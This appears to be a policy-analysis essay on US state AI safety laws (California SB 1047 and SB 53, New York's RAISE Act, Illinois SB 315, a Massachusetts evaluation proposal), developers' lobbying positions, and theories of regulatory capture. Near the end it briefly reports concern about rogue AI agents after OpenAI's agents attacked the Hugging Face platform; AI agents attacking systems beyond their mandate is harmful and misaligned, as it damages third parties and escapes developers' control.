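OpenAI also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Representative Zoe Lofgren, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state, as Meta had recently withheld some models from Europe. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. He also pointed out that opponents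 had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law. Officials could check both points, but they show only that a company would gain little by moving. Lofgren's European example made the threat to withhold models more credible than the threat to move.

Other claims were predictions that nobody could verify in 2024. Anthropic thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years. Ion Stoica, a cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers did later take the lead in open models, but SB 1047 never took effect, so their lead is little evidence of what the bill would have done. OpenAI's argument for federal rules depended on Congress acting, and Anthropic doubted it would do so in time. More than two years later, Congress has not passed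 a law on frontier safety.

The developers revealed less about one another than one might hope from Milgrom and Roberts' theory. OpenAI said the industry's voluntary commitments made AI more trustworthy overall. On the same day, Amodei told Newsom that some companies had adopted no safety policy, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. This was a useful correction from a competitor, and officials could confirm part of it on companies' websites. But Amodei did not name the companies or give an example of a misleading statement.

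The most specific allegation came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI earlier that year. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, violating internal safety procedures. A regulator with the power to demand records could have checked this. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup, and Anthropic asked legislators to narrow them.

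### What changed after Anthropic's letter

Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credits Anthropic with suggesting the most important amendment, which stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Credit for the other amendments is less clear. Wiener said he had addressed the concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the removal of a planned Frontier Model Division to stakeholders who worried about bureaucracy.

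SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, met several requests that the 2024 amendments had not.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the amendments | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI regulator | No division, but a board within an existing agency | No new regulator |
| Few penalties before harm occurs | Penalties for harm or imminent risk; court orders possible earlier | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow a plan |
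| Liability for catastrophes that depends on the quality of the safety plan | Included | Not included |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks required | No checks |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Contractors covered | Contractors not covered |

Anthropic described the amended SB 1047 as halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, told Anthropic in his newsletter, *AI #78*, that it had got most of what it wanted.

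People who wanted the bill to pass disagreed about whether the amendments had improved it. Anthropic thought safety testing was too new for the state to know which methods worked. In its view, officials might force companies to adopt bad methods, whereas a company afraid of liability would look for ones that prevented harm. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, considered many of the changes strict improvements, but thought a few large compromises with Anthropic had somewhat weakened the bill's protections. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, thought the amendments had left the framework intact but loosened developers' legal liability.

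The central question is whether the threat of liability after a catastrophe is enough to make developers take precautions. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will spend little to avoid liability for one. Anthropic recognised this and presented it as an advantage, since companies that honestly doubted the risk could ignore it and face the consequences if they were wrong. But the public would be harmed too, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The original bill was stronger on this point, provided that officials could have recognised bad safety practices.

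The amendments did not win over the bill's opponents. Dean Ball, a critic, conceded in *SB 1047 is Amended* that if AI were already as dangerous as supporters feared, the new version would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. He still opposed it because he thought policy should respond to known facts. A business coalition said in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill.

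The state Senate had approved the original bill 32–1 in May. The amended version passed the Assembly 49–15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29–9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. So the milder bill drew more votes against it in the Senate than the stricter one had. The national attention the bill attracted over the summer probably had more to do with this than its text did.

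### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any law had to rest on empirical evidence and keep up with the technology.

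Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that California might well need rules of its own, especially if Congress failed to act. His point about smaller models was closer to that of the business coalition, which had warned in August that cheaper and more efficient models would escape the bill. Parts of his message also resemble Amodei's letter. Both men wrote that methods for reducing catastrophic risk were evolving rapidly and that regulation had to be adaptable, but Amodei thought SB 1047 was probably flexible enough and Newsom did not. By stating its doubts openly, a developer that cautiously supports a bill also gives a governor respectable reasons to reject it.

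These similarities don't show where Newsom got his ideas, since all the arguments were public. In May, before most of the developers' letters, he had already warned against overregulating AI.

The public record shows how hard industry groups pressed for a veto. The Chamber of Progress and several other groups wrote to Newsom asking for one, as did eight members of Congress. In a coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), business groups said they would support "something similar" through an executive order or a bill the next year. Newsom then announced a panel of experts and promised to work on legislation, so these groups got roughly the delay they had suggested. But a governor who sincerely wanted better evidence might have done the same, and the record doesn't show what lobbyists told him in private or whether it changed his mind. Senator Scott Wiener complained in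 his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047. He signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to the scope of SB 1047 cannot have been decisive on its own. His objection to its strict standards could have been, because SB 53 sets hardly any.

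### How SB 53 became law

The panel's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation of developers' safety practices. It compared AI with the tobacco industry, whose companies had concealed what they knew about the harm their products did.

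Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models.

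The Assembly committee had approved an earlier version 10–0. By early September 2025, legislators had narrowed the bill, a change the committee's analysis attributes to opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the annual revenue above which a developer has the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. For any company with those duties, the maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

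The developers disagreed again, though less than before. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom without opposing the bill by name. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 goes a little way towards this by letting the emergency office accept federal rules in place of the state's, but only if they are at least as strict.

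Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the latest amendments, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described Anthropic as the first large AI company to support the bill. It was the only large developer on the committee's list of supporters, and none appears on the list of opponents, which consists of trade associations and business groups. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators made further changes, and complained that a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error was excessive.

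Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Meta, which had fought the earlier bill, called the new law a positive step. KQED's headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### Whether the dissent or the milder text mattered more

Anthropic's dissent may have made SB 53 possible. Newsom could sign the bill knowing that a leading developer had called it workable and that other companies already published similar plans. Anthropic also said that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. A developer that expects this has reason to prefer a rule that binds its rivals too.

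Developers were more openly divided over SB 1047, which failed, than over SB 53, which became law. In 2024, Anthropic and Musk leaned in favour of SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the five to publicly support SB 53. If dissent mattered most, SB 1047 should have had the better chance. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's support was firmer in 2025 and Newsom by then had his panel's report. Still, the largest difference between the two bills is how much they required. Legislators passed SB 1047 even though it required more, so the obstacle in 2024 was getting the governor to sign it.

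The milder text therefore explains the outcome better, but that doesn't make SB 53 a case of capture. The trade associations wanted changes they didn't get, and most of the companies would presumably have preferred no law. A light law may also have been sensible if nobody yet knew which safety methods worked. The removal of audits is the best candidate for capture. The panel had stressed independent evaluation, and according to the committee's analysis, legislators removed the audits in response to opponents. They may have had other reasons, such as doubts that there would be enough competent auditors by 2030.

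Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone could let companies adopt very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own safety plan, but not for having a weak one. Anthropic endorsed the bill even though it also lacked the liability rule that the company had called the core of its proposal.

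Even so, the state will learn things from SB 53 that it did not learn from the developers' letters. In 2024, a company could tell officials almost anything about its safety practices without penalty. The new law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Some of what the theory calls cheap talk can therefore now carry legal risk if it is false. The emergency office will still receive summaries instead of test records, and with the audits gone, no independent evaluator will check them.

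## When leading developers break with their industry: New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

California's legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it in September 2025. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts have considered similar clauses, and the companies' positions differed in each state. New York dropped audits from a bill that much of the industry fought and Anthropic criticised. Illinois adopted annual audits in a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. The Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter version, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI and Google opposed, but the two chambers have not yet agreed on a final text.

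Audits have therefore done better where at least one leading developer publicly backed a rule that most of its industry opposed. But the three bills also came at different times and gave auditors different things to check.

### How New York lost its audits

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally wanted developers to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, disclose serious incidents, and not fire employees who reported risks.

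As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) addressed the second aim by requiring an annual audit. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and checked whether the developer had complied with the act's safety requirements. Those included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the auditor would have had to judge whether models were safe enough, as well as whether the developer had followed its own plan.

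New York's final law does not require an audit, although *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state kept a single one, due when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. The final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed and replaced the 2025 article. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The single-audit account may come from the March 2025 text, which set a deadline for audits to begin once a developer qualified as large, but also required one every year.

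The bill had lost its audit requirement well before the governor's negotiations. Open States lists two rounds of amendments, on June 3 and June 9, 2025. The second produced the version that the legislature passed that month, and the text printed by the New York State Senate has no audit clause. MultiState reports that an earlier amendment also removed the whistleblower protections, because Bores's office thought existing labour law covered most of them. It gives no such explanation for the removal of the audits.

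| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |

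For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

Removing the audits did not satisfy the bill's opponents. On June 10, the day after the second round of amendments, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, told legislative leaders that the duties were unworkable and would force frontier developers to limit their work in the state. The trade association CCIA called for a veto. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend at least six figures opposing this and other New York AI bills.

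Anthropic did not break with the industry at this stage. Its cofounder Jack Clark called some of the bill's key definitions too broad or unclear and saw a real risk to smaller companies. He objected to the definition of a safety incident, the 72-hour deadline and possible multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations, and wanted state laws to concentrate on transparency. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but has a narrower definition of a safety incident and smaller fines, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

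Governor Kathy Hochul obtained most of these changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of California's weaker law. Legislators then negotiated some of their own measures back in, including the 72-hour deadline (California allows 15 days) and a new rule-making office, funded by the developers, within the state's financial regulator. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes in the new year. The final version takes effect in January 2027.

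By then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, they told the New York Times that it was good to have similar laws in two large states, and OpenAI called the combination "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry association, also welcomed the alignment with California. These endorsements are weak evidence that the two developers broke with their industry, because the governor had already secured a milder law and a trade association was saying much the same thing.

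A company's executives may also fund causes at odds with its endorsements. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned for the act, pointed out that Bores was the first target of Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund.

### From a liability shield to annual audits in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the protection covered cases in which AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have lost the protection if they caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill also required them to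 publish a safety plan but had no means of enforcing this requirement.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter legally when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, so a shield that developers would lose only through intent or recklessness would hold them to a very low standard. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. OpenAI later said that it had never supported the liability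 shield, which is hard to reconcile with its defence of the bill, since the shield was the bill's main benefit to developers.

This quarrel gave legislators a specific criticism that anyone could check by reading the bill, which they had mostly lacked in California. Anthropic named a provision in a rival's preferred bill and explained why it was dangerous. But the disagreement was about legal text, so neither company had to reveal anything about its models. The experts Munis interviewed also thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

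Legislators instead passed SB 315, modelled on the California and New York laws, and both companies supported it. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and undergo annual independent audits. No state had previously required such audits. The trade associations TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. TechNet told a committee in May that, without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, with only Republicans voting against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, with Anthropic's representatives present.

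TechNet presented its position as the whole industry's, as one would expect from Olson's theory of trade associations. But two of the most important developers had spoken for themselves, so legislators knew that some of the companies that would be audited did not share TechNet's worries about audits.

TechNet's objection would also have been stronger against New York's original audit than against the Illinois one. An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework and made the disclosures the law requires. A developer could promise to run four tests before each release, run all four, find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, release the model because the framework allows that, and still pass the audit. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, gave Dougherty a similar example and said the next step should be more outside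 evaluation of the risks themselves. The audit won't happen soon, because the law takes effect in January 2028.

### Evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate took that step on July 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315, when it passed an economic development bill that would require both kinds of outside check. The Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026) sets out an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and a separate evaluation of a developer's models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days.

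The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. They would have to assess each type of catastrophic risk and whether the models could automate AI research. They would also review the developer's latest risk report and say where they disagree, including on the overall level of risk. Within 30 days of giving the developer their findings, they would publish a version with limited redactions. In the biological-weapon example, the developer would still pass its compliance audit, but the public could learn that independent evaluators thought the model was dangerous.

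*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI asked the state to follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI.

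Fowler is right that the Massachusetts check goes deeper, but that is also the argument for it, since a car can pass its inspection and still have a dangerous engine. OpenAI's more specific objection was that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks that worry legislators. The amendment doesn't require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The deadlines depend on the calendar and on when the developer publishes its risk reports, and according to Ryan, the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. The reviews could still cause delay indirectly, because they would take up safety staff's time and a company might hold a model back to avoid a bad report.

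The Massachusetts High Technology Council also wanted the evaluations and audits omitted or substantially revised. In its letter to legislative leaders, *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (Mahoney, 2026), the council asked them to align any rules with federal and multistate standards where possible and to keep the $75 million for AI and emerging technologies that both chambers had put in the same bill. The council's position illustrates Stigler's view of what industries want from the state, although much of the money would go to firms too small for the safety rules to cover.

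As of early December 2026, nobody knows whether the proposal will become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House passed its own version 148–2 on July 8, without any rules for frontier AI. A conference committee of three senators and three representatives began trying to reconcile the two versions on July 30 and had not finished by December 3. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a common text by January 5, 2027. One of the chief negotiators was optimistic, while another said that legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in conference.

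The delay is not good evidence that OpenAI and Google are winning. The bill also deals with housing, university funding and a disputed change to a limit on state revenue, any of which could hold it up. The House passed its version before the Senate added the evaluations, so its vote was not a rejection of them. Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them.

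The main sponsor of the AI provisions, Senator Barry Finegold, is one of the six negotiators. In October he argued for state safeguards at an Axios event where Anthropic's logo appeared on the backdrop (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). A senator can properly speak alongside a company that supports their bill. But a developer that breaks with its industry can gain access and goodwill as well as a law, and these could help it when officials later decide how to apply the law.

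### Why audits did better in 2026

The developers' support probably helped the Illinois bill, but it is hard to say how much. Legislators could cite two companies willing to undergo audits, which made it difficult to argue that audits were impossible. The bill could have lost dozens of House votes and still passed, but some legislators may have voted for it only because leading developers did not object, and the final count doesn't show how many.

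New York is also a weaker example of what happens without a developer's support than it first appears. Its legislators removed the audits but kept the ban on unreasonably risky models, which developers had at least as much reason to fear. They passed the bill over the industry's objections, as California's legislators had done with SB 1047, and the ban was removed only when Hochul negotiated her changes. Industry opposition therefore doesn't easily explain why the legislature removed the audits but kept the ban.

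A company may also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass and wants a say in the details and some credit for the outcome. This may have been OpenAI's reason in Illinois, where the bill with the shield looked unlikely to pass and another bill was moving ahead. The explanation fits New York even better, because the public support came after there was a deal. Anthropic took a bigger risk in Massachusetts by backing a rule that its largest competitors opposed and whose fate was uncertain.

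Timing seems to explain more of the difference than the line-up of companies. When New York's legislators considered audits in spring 2025, no American state required developers to publish a safety framework, so an auditor would have had little standard material to check. California's law took effect in January 2026, so by the time Illinois acted, the largest developers already had to publish and follow safety frameworks. An annual check on whether they had done so was a much smaller addition.

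Attitudes to audits also changed in places where no developer had recently broken with the industry. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would add annual third-party checks to the act and require state accreditation for the checkers from 2029. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates calling for independent assessments, and covers proposals from federal officials and the industry.

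Anthropic's own position also changed. In 2025 Clark wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency, and a year later the company praised a bill that would send evaluators to inspect its models three times a year. Neither OpenAI nor Google had gone that far, so Anthropic can't have been catching up with them. More capable models or experience with the first state laws are more likely reasons, and they would have affected legislators as well.

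AI incidents gave legislators further reasons to act. The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said at the signing that AI had already inspired a mass shooting and that attackers had used it against a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release to the public. In September, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* linked the Massachusetts debate to growing concern about rogue AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Such public alarm fits Smith's finding that even united businesses tend to lose in Congress when voters oppose them. In the case of Mythos, public alarm is harder to separate from the developers' influence, because the public knew about the danger largely from what Anthropic chose to disclose.

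However, incidents and later dates don't explain why Illinois chose a compliance audit instead of an evaluation of risk. The developers' influence may be easier to see in that choice. OpenAI was willing to accept a yearly audit of its paperwork, but within weeks it was opposing evaluators who would test its models every four months. If Massachusetts enacts the evaluations anyway, that will be the best evidence so far that one dissenting developer can help legislators pass something its competitors strongly dislike. The bill could also fail because of a dispute over housing or taxes, which would be little evidence either way.

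### When one state's law becomes the limit for the next

Competing for a reputation for safety could push developers to support stronger laws. A company that wants customers, staff and officials to see it as responsible has to do more than its rivals, and more again once they catch up. The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern. In April, OpenAI backed a bill with a liability shield, and Anthropic publicly attacked it. By July, OpenAI supported annual audits, and Anthropic had begun to support something stricter.

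The state laws became stricter in a similar sequence. California required safety frameworks, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to enforce its law, and Illinois added audits. The Massachusetts Senate then added evaluations of the models themselves. Each later legislature could start from requirements that the largest developers had already accepted in another state.

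But once developers have accepted one state's law, it is also easy for other states to go no further. Less than three months after California enacted SB 53 with Anthropic's endorsement, Hochul used that law's wording to replace a New York bill that banned unreasonably risky models and allowed fines ten times as high. New Yorkers got a weaker law than their legislators had voted for, partly because California's law offered a respectable alternative. OpenAI now wants Massachusetts to treat the Illinois law in the same way. Fowler argued that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer", and companies have a legitimate interest in not having to follow different rules in every state. But Illinois and the other states would serve that interest equally well by adopting the Massachusetts rules.

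So far, none of these limits has lasted long. Illinois went beyond the California and New York laws within seven months of Hochul's signature. Whether the Illinois law lasts longer depends on whether legislators in other states want to go further and whether at least one developer is willing to say that going further is feasible.

A company can also improve its reputation almost as much by endorsing a weak bill as a strong one, because few customers or voters will read it. OpenAI could describe SB 3444 as reducing the risk of serious harm because it required a safety plan, but the plan was unenforceable and the shield would have weakened a developer's reason to be careful. Reputation gives companies a better incentive when knowledgeable outsiders read the text and explain the difference between a weak bill and a strong one, as Lior and Weil did.

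Anthropic was treated the same way in October 2026, when an AI safety bill it had drafted leaked. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". They thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise it, which suggests that its reputation among these advocates matters to it. Its rivals would have had little reason to object to a provision that made their own models harder to stop, and the advocates could object only because somebody had leaked the draft.

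## When a developer backs rules that burden its competitors

When a developer breaks with its industry to support a rule, critics often say the rule will hurt its competitors more. If they are right, rivalry can cause capture instead of preventing it, and the capture benefits one company or a group of similar companies rather than the whole industry. Anthropic has repeatedly faced this accusation for supporting state safety laws.

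### How a firm can profit from a costly rule

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising competitors' costs requires no such losses. It can be profitable even if every competitor survives, because firms with higher costs produce less, which lets the large firm charge more or sell more. Salop and Scheffman's examples include exclusive contracts, advertising races and government regulation. They note that a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

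Even if the rule also raises the large firm's own costs, the strategy pays as long as the market price rises by more than that firm's average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model of one dominant firm and many small ones, if the dominant firm keeps its output the same,

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]).

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy ε percent less and the small firms produce εₛ percent more. Suppose σ is 0.5, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, so the divisor is 2. A rule that adds $4 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $2 to its own average cost.

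This formula doesn't fit AI safety laws very well, because safety plans and audits add little to marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, and they examine fixed costs instead. A fixed cost helps the rule's backer mainly if it drives a competitor out, keeps a new one from entering, or leaves a competitor with too little money to keep up. To show that a developer would profit from a safety law, critics therefore need to identify a competitor that the law would seriously weaken, not just one that would have to pay.

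### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company is more likely to get a rule that burdens its competitors if somebody else supports the rule for a nobler reason. Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell illegal alcohol without competition. When Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

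Yandle also thought regulators had their own reasons to accept such rules. Simple requirements that apply to everyone are easier to enforce and seem fair, even if a more flexible rule would achieve the same result at lower cost. But a uniform requirement with a large fixed cost is hardest on small firms.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes most proposed AI safety rules, applies Yandle's theory to AI. It considers many safety advocates sincere but argues that established developers can use the advocates' arguments to burden smaller competitors. It gives competition as the likely motive, since developers have more to gain from a rule that protects them when competition is stronger. By its account, five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

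SB 53's supporters included both kinds of group. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic alongside a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups. But almost any popular rule that suits at least one company will attract a similar coalition, so the list doesn't show that Anthropic was acting as a bootlegger. The analogy is also imperfect. Bootleggers profited from the Sunday drinking that the Baptists wanted to stop, whereas a developer that already takes expensive precautions can gain from a safety law that works as its advocates hope, because competitors can no longer save money by skipping those precautions.

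R Street prefers private governance, with several organisations competing to set and enforce standards. That competition might limit capture. But a single private body founded by leading developers, like the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, could raise rivals' costs as easily as a public agency.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

The best-known modern example comes from tobacco. In 2009, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, supported the law alongside major public health groups. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

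The competitors' argument was reasonable, because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from a famous brand. The law also required the agency's permission for new products, while those already on sale in early 2007 could stay on the market. As the competitors had predicted, Philip Morris still had about half the market ten years later, though it might have kept that share anyway.

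Over the same ten years, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% to 14%. Taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes probably contributed too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the law caused. A law can protect the market leader and improve public health at the same time, and Philip Morris's support for this one doesn't show whether it did either.

### Who pays under a revenue threshold

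Suppose an AI safety law costs each developer $20 million a year for staff, testing and audits. Several recent laws apply in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers bear less of the burden.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
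| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $400 million | 5% | None |
| $50 million | 40% | None |

Without the threshold, the largest developer might welcome the law, because the cost could put the smallest one out of business. The threshold protects the smallest developer, but the $600 million developer pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the market leader does and competes with a slightly smaller company that pays nothing.

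A threshold can also discourage growth. If a developer keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar it earns, it has to grow from $500 million to $600 million in revenue just to recover the $20 million. It might prefer to stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger company. Legislators can reduce this effect by phasing duties in as a company grows. California does this to some extent by giving smaller frontier developers lighter duties instead of none.

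Few companies are likely to fall just above the revenue threshold. California's full duties apply only to a company that has also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most companies that can afford to do so are either much larger or have very rich backers. The state also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

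### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to a post by Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

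Anthropic replied more fully a week later. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm startups because they were among its most important customers. He said the company preferred a single national standard but had supported a state law because Congress was too slow.

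The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush startups. The point about customers is weaker. Anthropic benefits from startups that build products on its models, but it could still gain if fewer startups trained their own models or built on free ones.

Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for state legislation. R Street counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in one year, and Anthropic had criticised one of the most prominent, New York's RAISE Act.

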